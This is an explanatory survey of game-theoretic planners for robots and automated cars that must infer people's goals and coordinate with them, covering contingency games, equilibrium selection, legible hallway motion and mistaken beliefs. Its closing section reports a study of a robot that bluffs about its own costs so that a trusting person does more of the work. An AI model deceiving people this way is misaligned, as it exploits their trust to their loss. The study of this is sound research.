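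A car that acts on its single best guess of a pedestrian's goal steers for the gap that will open if that guess is right. In one simulated encounter, the first few observations by chance favoured the wrong kerb as the pedestrian's goal. The car steered for the gap it expected, the pedestrian walked into its path, and it hit her. The car had the right form of objective and the right model of how she responds to cars, but it had the wrong value for one number, her goal.

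Peters and colleagues have the car plan for both goals at once. Let $b$ be the probability that she is going left. The car makes one plan for each goal, $u^L$ and $u^R$, and minimises the expected cost

$$b\,J(u^L\mid\text{left})+(1-b)\,J(u^R\mid\text{right})\quad\text{such that }u^L_t=u^R_t\text{ for all }t<t_b$$

Until the branching time $t_b$, the two plans must be identical, because the car has not yet determined the pedestrian's goal. After that they can differ. The pedestrian's path under each goal is her best response to the car's plan for that goal. The expected cost gives an unlikely goal little weight, but the rule against collisions applies in full to every goal on the list, so the shared part of the plan must leave a safe way to continue under either goal.

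The car updates $b$ at each step with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a goal in proportion to how well it predicted her latest position:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(x\mid\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

Suppose the car predicts her next position every fifth of a second, its predictions for the two goals are always 20 centimetres apart, and her real positions scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Each time she steps exactly where the car predicts for the left-hand goal, the odds in favour of that goal rise by a factor of 1.65. Starting from even odds, its probability is 62 per cent after one such step and 88 per cent after four. Peters and colleagues treat the goal as known at about 96 per cent, which here takes seven steps, or 1.4 seconds. The car can estimate this branching time before she moves by simulating her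 along each of the two predicted paths and running the same calculation.

The car uses the estimate to work out how long it can safely put off its decision. At 8 metres per second, it covers about 11 metres in 1.4 seconds and needs another 8 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It can therefore hold its speed until the pedestrian's goal is clear if she is 25 metres away, but it has to slow down now if she is 15 metres away.

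Earlier planners are extreme versions of this one. If the car assumes her goal will become clear immediately, it in effect plans for the most likely goal alone. If it assumes her goal will never become clear, it treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard.

Peters and colleagues simulated six-second encounters from 70 starting positions, for both goals and five levels of randomness in how people move. They did the same for a car overtaking a driver who might change lanes. Planners that made a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others. Every planner that planned for both goals failed in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters, including the one that assumed it would never learn the person's goal. The safety therefore came from planning for both goals, and estimating when the goal would become clear made the driving more efficient. A car that always assumed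 it would know the goal one step later lost much of that efficiency, so the estimate has to be reasonably good.

The robot's list of goals is fixed in advance. If the pedestrian has dropped her keys and stops to look for them, neither plan fits her movement, but Bayes' rule will still raise the probability of whichever goal fits slightly better.

### Learning which goals are likely

Contingency games start from a short list of goals. Jain and colleagues train a neural network to produce the possible goals and their probabilities from a second or two of movement. The training data are recorded interactions without labels for what the drivers wanted. The network proposes goals, a game solver turns them into paths, and training adjusts the network until those paths resemble the recorded ones. On the road, the network produces goals without the solver and can draw 1,000 of them in about 7 milliseconds.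 The planner sorts these into two groups and plans for both, using the method of Peters and colleagues.

In the main test, the robot's car meets another car at an intersection. The other car either goes straight or turns left across the robot's path, and it moves almost the same way in both cases until it enters the intersection. Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials and compared their method with the gradient method of Liu and colleagues. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did in trials where the robot knew the true goal. The table gives the share of collisions when the other car turned left.

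| What the robot plans for | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range of likely goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal, given past traffic | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The goal that best fits the movement | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| The same, starting from a typical goal in past traffic | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A goal drawn at random from past traffic, ignoring the movement | 17.83% | 7.59% |

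Estimating the other car's goal from its movement worked hardly better than ignoring the movement. Before the car reaches the intersection, every plausible goal fits its movement about equally well, so the estimate stays close to its starting value, as with the collision cost in the doorway game. The robot then in effect acts on a random guess, and it may be going too fast to yield by the time the other car's turn is obvious.

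Most of the improvement came from learning what drivers usually do there. The network had learned that about half of them turn left, so it did not rule out a turn just because the car was still driving straight. Planning for the whole range of goals further improved safety. It was slightly less efficient when the other car went straight on. In that case, committing to the most probable goal worked best.

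The network also gives a less certain estimate when a person's movements don't reveal their goal. Jain and colleagues tested it on two simulated cars in a single lane, where the rear car's preferred speed was unknown. When the rear car wanted to go more slowly than the front one, the network's estimate was narrow and accurate. When it wanted to go faster and was stuck, the network returned roughly the two-peaked spread it had learned from past traffic. The 2021 method that ignores hard limits goes wrong when the rear car is stuck.

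A camera can give a robot clues about a person's goal that movement doesn't. In one set of 500 simulations, cars that turned left were always blue and cars that went straight were always red, so colour played the role of a turn signal. When the other car turned left and arrived first, a robot that could see the colour never collided, while one that relied on movement alone collided 1.57 per cent of the time. In another set, trucks could not turn left because of a height limit. The network learned this from the pictures and steered more smoothly around trucks.

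In each of these tests, the other cars came from the same mixture of drivers as the training data. A robot that learned at one intersection that trucks never turn left would confidently expect the wrong manoeuvre at another where they do. This could happen even if it had the truck driver's cost function exactly right, because its error would be in how common it thinks each goal is.

### Two pedestrians and two moments of certainty

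With two people on the road, the robot may learn their goals at different times, but the plan in *Contingency Games* has a single branching time for everyone. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) placed a second pedestrian behind the first, who started moving between 1.2 and 2 seconds after the first did. A planner with one branching time must either branch when the first pedestrian's goal is clear and act as if it also knew the second's, or keep hedging against both until the second's goal is clear, even though it already knows the first's.

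The robot's plan starts as one path and splits into two when the first pedestrian's goal becomes clear. Each of those paths splits again when the second pedestrian's goal becomes clear. Until each split, the plan must be the same for all the goals the robot can't yet tell apart.

In 100 pairs of simulations with identical starting conditions, the robot passed both pedestrians safely and in time in 94 runs with the new planner and 66 with the old one. Both planners succeeded in 62 pairs, only the new one in 32, only the old one in 4, and neither in 2. Where both succeeded, the new planner's driving cost was 15 per cent lower and its movements were smoother.

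The failures occurred when the two pedestrians were close together and wanted to go to opposite sides. Sometimes the robot slowed so much near the first pedestrian that it had no way past the second. At other times the solver had not finished reconciling the branches, and the robot came too close.

Splitting the problem into parts that run in parallel cut the average solving time from 1.72 seconds to 0.46, but each simulated step lasts only 0.2 seconds, so a real robot would still fall behind. The number of goal combinations also doubles with every person who has two possible goals, so ten people would give 1,024. In the overtaking example, four vehicles with uncertain goals gave 16 combinations, and each step took about 2 seconds to solve.

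A robot that hedges well can still fail to reach its goal, because these planners look only a few seconds ahead. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the examples of a car that avoids every collision but misses its exit, and warehouse robots that give way to each other forever. They add an upper layer that uses a formal description of the task to work out which moves the robot must never make and which it must eventually make. Each new situation then starts another contingency game within those rules. They tested the system in a driving simulation and on robots.

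### When the simulated people are players

In most of these tests, a game solver controls the person. Liu and colleagues generated the other vehicles' movements by solving a game with hidden parameters, and Peters and colleagues did the same for the jaywalker's. The robot then tried to estimate those parameters, correctly assuming that the movements came from such a game. Its model of the person's objective therefore had the right form, and only the parameter values could be wrong. The person always played an equilibrium, apart from some random variation.

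Real people depart from the model in ways that random scatter does not imitate. The drivers in the Delft experiments held a pedal position and then changed it abruptly. A planner with a one-second memory would often observe only steady driving and infer that the driver is content with her speed, just before she brakes. A pedestrian who is looking at her phone doesn't respond to the car at all. Planning for both kerbs she might be heading for would help with the uncertainty about her goal, but the model would still wrongly predict that she will react to the car.

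Failure in these simulations is therefore stronger evidence than success. The designers chose conditions that suit their planner, so a planner that fails there is unlikely to do better on a street, while one that succeeds has passed only the easiest version of the problem. The 17 per cent collision rate of the planner that used the best-fitting goal is stronger evidence about real traffic than the 0 per cent rate of the planner that beat it.

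Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, drop the assumption that the form of the objective is known, arguing that nobody can expect to know the structure of the game behind real human data. Their robot uses neural networks instead of a hand-written cost function, and learns from 50 recorded encounters how agents move and what they avoid. They tested it on a circle 8 metres across, where the robot and four other agents had to swap sides through the middle. The robot collided in 1 per cent of tests, compared with none for a robot that knew the exact game, 2 per cent for one that knew the game's form but not the others' exact parameters, and 17 per cent for one that ignored the others.

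So a robot can do well with an objective of the wrong form. But the motions of the other four agents were again game solutions, and so were the recordings the robot learned from. Sun and colleagues leave tests on human data to future work.

Few tests have involved real people. Liu and colleagues ran their chase on a small wheeled robot, which followed first another robot and then a single person, at no more than 0.8 metres per second. It estimated where the person was heading and kept up without a collision. However, they did not compare their method with another, and a robot following someone does not have to settle who goes first. In the 2026 studies of goal estimation, Jain and colleagues state that their work involved no human participants, and Lechardoy and colleagues used simulated pedestrians that each solved their own optimisation problem.

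One equilibrium planner did meet a real driver. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, sent an automated Renault Zoé to an intersection without signals on a closed test track in France, where it met a car with a person at the wheel. Their planner searches for a pair of plans, one for each car, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

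$$(\text{most that the Zoé could gain by switching})+(\text{most that the driver could gain by switching})$$

The sum is zero at an equilibrium. The planner can't try every alternative plan, so it tests a random sample and may miss a beneficial switch. It finds an answer in under 50 milliseconds, and Naidja and colleagues report that the car handled critical encounters with comfortable, humanlike movements.

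This is better evidence about people than any of the simulations, but it doesn't test whether a robot can estimate a person's goal. The planner gives the driver a cost function with the same three parts as the car's own (safety, comfort and travel time), and its search does not estimate from her driving how she weighs them. An encounter can go smoothly even if the planner models the driver poorly, because she can brake to make up for the car's mistakes.

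Researchers could also test goal estimation on the same track. They could privately tell each driver to turn left or go straight, then compare a car that acts on its best guess of the driver's goal with one that plans for both goals. They would know each driver's true goal, but not how much she cares about comfort or her distance from the car.

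## A shared table and a hallway: several equilibria to choose from

A robot that knows a driver's goal and every weight in her objective could still collide with her if each side picks the equilibrium that suits it best. The cars that Engle and colleagues simulated collided this way. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes the same failure in a chase, where the pursuer computes an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader computes one in which it turns left. Better estimates of the objectives would not help, because each side would still not know which equilibrium the other has in mind.

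### Working out which equilibrium people are heading for

In 2020, Peters and colleagues had a robot estimate which equilibrium the people around it have settled on. They assumed that the robot already knows everyone's objective and that the people have reached an equilibrium among themselves through cues too subtle for a robot to detect.

Each simulated agent has to reach a goal while avoiding the others, and prefers low speeds and little effort. The robot starts a game solver from 50 random sets of rough plans, because different starts can lead to different local equilibria. With two agents whose paths crossed, the solver found two equilibria, one for each agent going first. With three agents it found eight: the six orders in which they can pass one at a time, and two in which all three circle round each other, clockwise or anticlockwise. The robot uses each equilibrium to predict where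 every agent will be a tenth of a second later, and lowers that equilibrium's weight according to how far off the prediction is. It then carries out its own part of the equilibrium with the highest weight.

Over 100 simulated encounters between three agents, this robot predicted paths better than one that picked an equilibrium at random, mainly in the middle of the ten-second prediction, when the agents sort out who goes first. When the robot also chose its own movements this way, costs fell for all three agents. As in most of the tests of goal estimation, the simulated people followed an equilibrium of the game that the robot was solving, and Peters and colleagues left testing with real people for later work. But if people in a building keep right out of custom, the robot can detect that they are heading for that equilibrium and join them, even if its cost function has no term for the custom.

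### Two arms at one table

Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied two simulated arms that share a table. Each has to pick up its own object and put it down somewhere else, and they get in each other's way. The robot's planner controls one arm, and a person or a simulated person controls the other. The cost to agent $i$ is

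$$c_i=\begin{cases}\text{the time its movement takes}&\text{if the arms do not collide}\\ \infty&\text{if they do}\end{cases}$$

The planner generates seven possible movements for each arm, adds the option of staying still, and simulates all 64 combinations. It keeps the Nash equilibria and drops any that is worse for both sides than another. Usually several remain, some in which the robot finishes first and some in which the person does. The planner scores each remaining equilibrium $a$ by multiplying two probabilities:

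$$p(a)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda_n\min(c_R,\,c_P)}\;\times\;p(a\mid h)$$

The exponential represents a social norm. It gives more weight to the equilibrium with the shortest finishing time for either side, so in practice whoever has the quicker clear path goes first. The other factor describes this particular person, given the movement so far, $h$. It depends on a hidden variable $\theta$ with two values, one for equilibria that favour the robot ($c_R<c_P$) and one for those that favour the person ($c_P<c_R$).

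To estimate $\theta$, the planner can't compare the past with its current equilibria, because all of them start from where the arms are now. It goes back to the equilibria $a^0$ that it found at the start and measures how far the real movement has strayed from each:

$$p(a^0\mid h)\propto e^{-\lambda_\alpha\,\text{dist}(a^0,\,h)},\qquad p(\theta\mid h)=\sum_{a^0\text{ of type }\theta}p(a^0\mid h)$$

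It then divides the probability of each $\theta$ equally among the current equilibria of that type.

In a made-up example, the two factors favour different equilibria. Suppose the person goes first in one equilibrium and finishes in 4 seconds, while the robot goes first in the other and finishes in 5. With $\lambda_n=1$, the norm favours the person going first by a factor of $e$, so before anybody moves the planner puts the chance of this at 73 per cent. She then hangs back. The movement so far is 10 centimetres from the path in which the robot goes first and 30 centimetres from the other. With $\lambda_\alpha=10$ per metre, that favours the robot going first by a factor of $e^2$. Combining the two factors gives a 73 per cent chance that the robot goes first, and the robot reaches for its object.

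Schwarting and colleagues include a driver's character in her objective. At the shared table, though, two people can have identical objectives and differ only in who they expect to give way. Someone who always reaches across first may be used to others making room. A robot that infers she is in a hurry will wrongly expect her to rush when she has the table to herself.

### Simulated partners and real ones

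Bansal and colleagues compared their planner with three others over 30 simulated trials. One always chose the equilibrium that was best for the robot, one followed the norm alone, and a defensive one assumed that the person would get in its way as much as possible. The simulated person behaved in one of the same three ways, chosen at random. The simulation counted a collision whenever it had to halt the arms just before they touched. Their planner had fewer than half the collisions of what Bansal and colleagues call the best baseline, and finished sooner. The defensive robot had the fewest collisions of all but was the slowest, so it can't be that baseline.

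With real people the advantage disappeared. Six participants controlled the other arm with a gamepad, for six trials each with the selfish robot, the defensive robot and the full method. The full method completed the task about as fast as the selfish robot, while the defensive robot took 36 per cent longer than the selfish one. But the full method had the most safety stops, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. All three robots had far fewer stops than in simulation, so the differences between them were small, and with six participants Bansal and colleagues ran no significance tests.

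The people were adapting too. Stops became rarer over the trials with the selfish and defensive robots, whose behaviour hardly changed, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned what to expect. If a robot always reaches straight for its object, a person soon learns to wait. With the full method, stops rose at first and then levelled off, perhaps because the robot's behaviour kept changing. The researchers also note that the robot could act faster than a person with a gamepad, which may have encouraged people to let it go first.

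In a separate pilot with four people, one person acted naturally throughout, unaware that the partner had been told to be either selfish or defensive. The pairs took about the same time overall in both cases, so the same person can accept either equilibrium, depending on the partner. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which $\theta$ is a personality that stays constant during an interaction. If the person is also trying to work out who the robot expects to yield, the robot's own behaviour changes what it is estimating. A simple robot with predictable behaviour may then coordinate better than a more sophisticated one that tries to infer the person's objectives.

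In the conference's published reviews of Bansal and colleagues' work, one reviewer asked whether encounters between people and robots follow an equilibrium at all when both sides keep adapting. Another pointed out that repeated games have many more equilibria, including ones in which the two sides take turns, as drivers did in Shirado's experiment.

### What a convention supplies

In the doorway game, the person's choice depends on $q$, her estimate of the chance that the robot goes. In equilibrium $q$ must match what the robot does, but the definition doesn't specify how she arrives at $q$ before the robot has done anything. A designer who controls both sides can assign the roles in advance. For example, in one of the comparison strategies in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), one robot arm always takes the region it prefers and the other yields.

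Strangers often rely on a convention, which the philosopher David Lewis defined as a regularity that solves a coordination problem and sustains itself. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) uses this definition. If everybody in a building keeps right, keeping right is each person's best response, so the convention is an equilibrium. Because of the convention, everybody also expects that same equilibrium before they meet. Without a convention, people may settle on whichever option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) represents this by giving each equilibrium a score for how much it stands out.

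A robot can also change what the person expects during the encounter. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) considers a corridor where a robot and a person block each other because of the sides they prefer. The robot breaks the deadlock by committing quickly to one side.

### Signalling a side in a hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested how such signals work on people. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and nearly 6 metres long, and had 45 participants walk back and forth placing stickers at each end while a robot travelled the other way at a third of a metre per second. Each participant met five versions of the robot, which differed only in what its movement was meant to convey. All five planned their motion assuming that the person would keep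 walking at a constant velocity, so none solved a game.

The signalling versions model an observer who watches the robot's path and guesses its intention, giving more probability to intentions that the path serves well. The planner rewards movements that would help this observer guess correctly early on. In one version the intention is the end of the hallway the robot is heading for, and in two others it is a passing side. One of those two picks the side at random before the encounter and sticks to it, while the other keeps choosing the side that the person seems less likely to take. A fourth version, called Social Momentum, exaggerates the robot's movement toward whichever passing side is already emerging.

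| What the robot's movement conveys | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emerging side, exaggerated | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| A side that adapts to the person | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side picked at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

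The second column shows how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were already on course to pass at least 80 centimetres apart. Signalling the robot's destination did not help, because the person could already see which end of the hallway it was heading for. The person needs to know which equilibrium the robot is aiming for, and the destination is the same in both.

People in the study had their own convention about which side to pass on, and 69 per cent of all encounters followed it. The share was 76 per cent when the robot signalled nothing and 51 per cent when it signalled a side picked at random. The random signal still settled encounters almost a second earlier than no signal, so an early, clear commitment helped even when it went against the convention half the time. However, participants did not rate the robot that signalled at random as more competent than the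 one that gave no signal, and some complained that it didn't adapt to them.

It is less certain that people understood the signals. A robot that steps aside early widens the predicted gap even if the person ignores it. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. In every version, however, the person did more than three quarters of the avoiding.

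In a second study, 45 new participants listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Goyal and colleagues expected signals to help distracted people more, but found no evidence of that. The conflict was still settled earlier with signals, at 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum and 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side, compared with 0.81 seconds with no signal. The participants' ratings of the robots no longer differed.

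### Who has the advantage

Game theorists have also tried to settle the choice by calculation. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a procedure by Harsanyi and Selten that filters equilibria by whether another would be better for everybody, by symmetry and by risk dominance. For two equilibria like those at the doorway, the risk-dominant one is the one that the two sides would lose more by abandoning alone, with their losses multiplied together. If the person goes first, she would lose $d_P$ by waiting instead, and the robot would lose $C_R-d_R$ by going. Comparing this with the reverse case, the person should go first if

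$$d_P\,(C_R-d_R)>d_R\,(C_P-d_P)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{C_P}{d_P}<\frac{C_R}{d_R}$$

The player with less to lose in a collision, relative to how much of a hurry it is in, goes first. This rule does not determine who goes first when the two players are identical.

This can be compared with what people did in an experiment from July 2026. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a crossing game on screens, in groups of three whose members did not know whom they were facing. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both could only speed up or slow down. Each started with 50 points and lost points for every change of speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50, and a collision left the car with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

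In 3,456 encounters, the order of passing followed the starting positions and speeds, as in the Delft merging experiment. When neither side had a head start, the car went first more often. Risk dominance predicts this because the car has less to lose, but the mixed equilibrium predicts the opposite. In a simplified game with a single choice between going and waiting, and no penalty for changing speed, the mixed equilibrium has the car going one time in five and the pedestrian one time in four. The players may also have brought habits from real streets, where people usually let cars go first, and the experiment can't separate habit from calculation.

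Yang and colleagues conclude that people coordinate through shared norms rather than explicit reasoning about Nash equilibria, but they did not fit an equilibrium model to the data. In the best encounters, one player sped up while the other held a steady speed and let the first through. To an observer, this looks like a pure equilibrium. The norms explain how the players reached that equilibrium rather than the other one.

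Yang and colleagues identify three norms. The first is respect for whichever side has the advantage. The second is predictability: in good encounters, a neural network trained on the recordings could predict early who would go first, while in collisions the outcome stayed uncertain until late. The third, which has the weakest support, is that the players' social value orientations should complement each other, with the two angles adding up to about 90°. In the formula used for this norm, the distances travelled cancel out, and the sum is 90° whenever the two players' current speeds, after scaling, average to normal, so two players who both keep to a normal speed until they collide would count as well aligned.

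The researchers also wrote the norms into instructions for large language models and trained small, fast networks to copy one model's decisions. When identical copies of a network played each other, those without the rule about advantage scored worse, because nothing led one copy to go and the other to yield. In a test with 24 new people, pairs of a person and the network with all three norms scored 43 per cent more in total than pairs of people had in the main experiment, but only 12 per cent more than pairs of a person and a network whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions first.

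## Drivers who misjudge each other's objectives

An automated car that uses an ordinary inverse game assumes that the driver next to it already knows the car's objective. If she is wrong about that objective, she best responds to the one she thinks the car has, and the car wrongly attributes the effect of her mistake to her own objective.

The corridor example shows how her error becomes the robot's. Suppose a person whose goal is $g$ metres to the right of the centre line believes that the robot's goal is $\hat r$ metres to the right, when the robot really prefers the line itself. In the equilibrium she works out, her own position is

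$$x=1.5g-0.5\hat r$$

With $g=0.4$ and $\hat r=0.6$, she expects the robot on her right, at 0.7 metres, so she walks at 0.3 to leave it room. The robot assumes that she knows it prefers the centre line, so it solves $1.5g=0.3$ and estimates her goal as 0.2, half the true value. The wrong estimate still explains her current position exactly. Once she notices that the robot is keeping to the centre, she will move out to 0.6, which the robot can explain only as a change in her goal.

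### Two cars that want the same lane

Khan and colleagues call a method that makes this assumption level-1 inference. Their alternative, level-2 inference, also estimates what each agent believes about the others' objectives. (These levels count layers of belief, unlike those in level-k reasoning, which count steps of thinking.)

In one example, two cars drive side by side and both want the top lane. The first car is already there and expects the second to stay in the bottom lane, while the second expects the first to leave the top lane. The first car therefore has no reason to make room, and the second holds back, waiting for the first to leave. An observer who assumes that both cars know each other's targets may conclude that both want to stay in their current lanes. The observer's predictions will be right for the next few seconds but wrong once the second car moves over.

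In the level-2 model, each car solves its own imagined game. Write $\theta^1$ for car 1's real target and $\theta^{1,2}$ for its belief about car 2's target, and likewise for car 2. If $\Gamma$ is the game for a given pair of targets, then

$$\text{car 1 plays its half of }\,\Gamma(\theta^{1},\theta^{1,2}),\qquad \text{car 2 plays its half of }\,\Gamma(\theta^{2,1},\theta^{2})$$

Each car plays an equilibrium strategy, but the two strategies come from different games and may not be best responses to each other. The observer estimates the four numbers that best explain the observed motion, compared with two in level-1 inference. With ten cars, the observer would need a hundred sets of parameters instead of ten.

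Khan and colleagues simulated the lane change 64 times on a road with two lanes, each 2 metres wide. Both cars wanted to drive in the middle of the top lane, 1 metre from the edge of the road. The second car started almost level with the first, and the two had to stay at least 2 metres apart. Only the cars' beliefs about each other's target varied, from 0.5 to 4 metres from the edge. When both beliefs were correct, the second car changed lanes safely. With moderately wrong beliefs it often still changed lanes, though sometimes aggressively. With larger errors, the cars blocked each other at first and then resolved the conflict, and still larger errors often left them blocking each other. A car's wrong belief about its neighbour can therefore be harmless up to a point, like a robot's wrong estimate of a person's objective.

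The researchers then ran both inference methods on one of the runs that began with a deadlock. Both methods started from a guess of 2 metres, the middle of the road, for every target, and at first their estimates stayed near it. Both eventually found the drivers' real targets, but only the level-2 method could explain the deadlock. It inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road, which was false. When the second driver began to change lanes, the method quickly found that driver's true belief. It never pinned down the first driver's belief exactly, because that belief stopped affecting the car's movement once the two cars had separated, but it did infer that the first driver expected the other to prefer the bottom lane.

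The false explanation at the start is an example of a general difficulty. Several sets of beliefs may fit the same motion about equally well. Khan and colleagues prove that the level-2 problem is not convex, even in simple games. In their counterexample, two guesses have errors of 0.06 and 0.60, and the guess halfway between them has an error of 0.40, more than their average. A search that only takes steps that reduce the error can therefore stop at the wrong answer.

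For games with linear movement and quadratic costs, they also derive upper and lower limits on the error of level-1 inference when agents' beliefs differ. The upper limit is small when the agents imagine nearly the same game, and zero when they imagine exactly the same one. The lower limit rises as the imagined games move away from their average, so in these games no choice of shared objectives can remove the error. The lower limit does not apply to every game. In the corridor, the person at 0.3 metres and the robot at −0.1 are exactly in equilibrium for goals of 0.2 and 0, although she has a different goal and a different game in mind. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that two agents understand each other. A better fit by the level-2 method does not prove that they misunderstand each other either, because any level-1 explanation is also a level-2 explanation in which all the beliefs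 are correct, so the best level-2 fit can never be worse than the best level-1 fit.

### When both cars are learning

The cars in these simulations never revised their beliefs. Real drivers do, so an automated car that estimates a driver's objective is learning from someone who is still learning about the car. Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, simulate two automated cars that meet at an intersection. Each car has a number that sets how strongly it avoids being close to the other, and a low number makes it aggressive. Neither car knows the other's number.

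Suppose car A is aggressive and car B wrongly thinks A is cautious. B drives on, expecting A to brake. If A assumes that B knows how aggressive A is, A can explain B's driving only by concluding that B is very aggressive too. B can make the same mistake about A. These errors come from each car assuming that the other knows its objectives, so better sensors would not help.

The usual update compares the action that the game predicts for B, $\pi_B$, with the action that A observes, $a_B$, and adjusts A's estimate $\hat\theta_B$ to reduce the difference:

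$$\hat\theta_B\leftarrow\hat\theta_B-\alpha\,\big(\pi_B(\hat\theta_B,\theta_A)-a_B\big)\,\frac{\partial\pi_B}{\partial\hat\theta_B}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The mistake is using $\theta_A$, A's real objective, which B doesn't know. Soltanian and Zhang's method, N-PACE, replaces it with $\hat\theta_A$, an estimate of what B currently believes about A. A updates this estimate by applying B's learning rule to A's own actions, which B can see.

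In the corridor, the uncorrected robot predicts 0.3 metres, observes 0.3 metres and keeps its estimate at 0.2. A robot that accounted for the person's false belief would predict $1.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.6=0$ metres. With the same step size as before, the 0.3-metre error would raise its estimate to 0.38 in one step.

Soltanian and Zhang ran the intersection 300 times with random levels of aggressiveness.

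| How each car treats the other | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Both know each other's objectives | 0 | 1.50 s |
| Assumes the other knows its objective | 13 | 1.59 s |
| Tracks what the other has learned (N-PACE) | 4 | 1.60 s |
| N-PACE, and signals its own objective | 0 | 1.50 s |
| Prepares for the worst objective the other might have | 2 | 1.65 s |

Chance would produce a split as uneven as 13 against 4 about 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence for the correction by itself is moderate. Signalling helped more. Each car was penalised for any error in the other's estimate of its objective, so it drove in a way that made the objective easier to guess. The cars used about 12 per cent more control effort and crossed as quickly as cars that knew each other's objectives.

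In an earlier version of the work, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) show one such collision in a lane merge. On a scale from 0 (most aggressive) to 100 (most cautious), the car in the lane was at 5 and the merging car was at 80. Each car initially assumed that the other was at 100. When the cars knew each other's numbers, the merging car gave way. When each wrongly assumed that the other knew its number, they collided. With N-PACE, the merging car gave way again, slightly late. The researchers chose these starting conditions to show the failure, and they note that the wrong assumption doesn't always cause a collision.

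The same bias can spoil cooperation. In another simulation, two players landed a spacecraft together. One steered and knew only the target's horizontal position, and the other controlled the thrust and knew only its vertical position. When each assumed that the other knew the target's full position, their estimates overshot and the craft came down in the wrong place. With N-PACE, it landed closer to the target.

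Soltanian and Zhang prove that, in games where an agent's actions depend linearly on its own parameter, the corrected estimates converge if the steps are small enough and the motion is varied enough to learn from. Without the correction, each side's error feeds into the other's, and the estimates may fail to converge whatever the step size.

However, N-PACE requires the other side's learning rule and, ideally, its first guess. Two cars with the same software can have both, and if they start from the same guesses, they keep identical estimates throughout. In the lane merge, the method still found the right objectives when each car was wrong by up to 70 per cent about the other's first guess, or by up to 55 per cent about the other's initial uncertainty. It began to diverge with larger errors about the first guess. A robot knows neither a person's learning rule nor their first guess, and Soltanian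 and Zhang leave learning them to future work.

### A robot that gains from a misunderstanding

Signalling its objective helps a robot when both sides lose from confusion, but in some tasks the robot does better if the person gets its objective wrong. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot that knows both objectives and works with a person who knows only her own. It compares four models of the person that the robot could use. In the first, she already knows the robot's objective, so the robot plays the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the second, an optimistic model, she believes whatever objective the robot wants her to. In the third, she is fully rational and realises that the robot may act to influence her beliefs. In the fourth, she is trusting and learns from the robot's actions, but assumes that it is never trying to influence her.

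In the example, a robot and a person set a table in two trips. On each trip, each can bring up to two plates, but they can't both carry at once. Each one's reward is the number of plates on the table at the end, minus a cost for each trip of $\theta$ times the square of the number of plates it carries. The robot's $\theta$ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The comparison table shows the robot's plan under each model when the person starts out fairly confident that the robot finds carrying easy.

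| The robot's model of the person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Believes whatever the robot wants | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A second plate on the same trip adds 1 to the robot's reward and subtracts $4\theta-\theta=3\theta$, so an honest robot brings only one plate if its $\theta$ is above one third. When a trusting person sees a single plate, she concludes that the robot finds plates hard to carry, and she brings the next two herself. But the robot's $\theta$ is 0.2, so it could easily have brought both. Bluffing gives the robot $3-\theta$ and honesty gives it $4-8\theta$, so the robot does better by bluffing whenever $\theta$ is above one seventh. A rational person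 can work this out too. If she starts out confident that carrying is easy for the robot, one plate won't change her mind, so the robot doesn't bluff, but if she starts out with no idea, the bluff still works.

In the trusting case, the robot predicts the person's choice correctly because it has caused her to be wrong about its objective. The example also depends on equilibrium selection. If both sides knew everything, the person carrying all the plates would also be an equilibrium, but Losey and Sadigh assume that both expect the one in which the robot does the work.

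Being misled can benefit the person. In a second simulation, a person and a robot push a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulls it the wrong way. The simulated person concludes that the robot's objective gives little weight to the goal and takes over. Both have lower costs than when the robot plays the Nash equilibrium. But when the simulated person does not learn from the robot at all, the robot wastes effort by pulling the table back and can do worse than with the simpler strategies.

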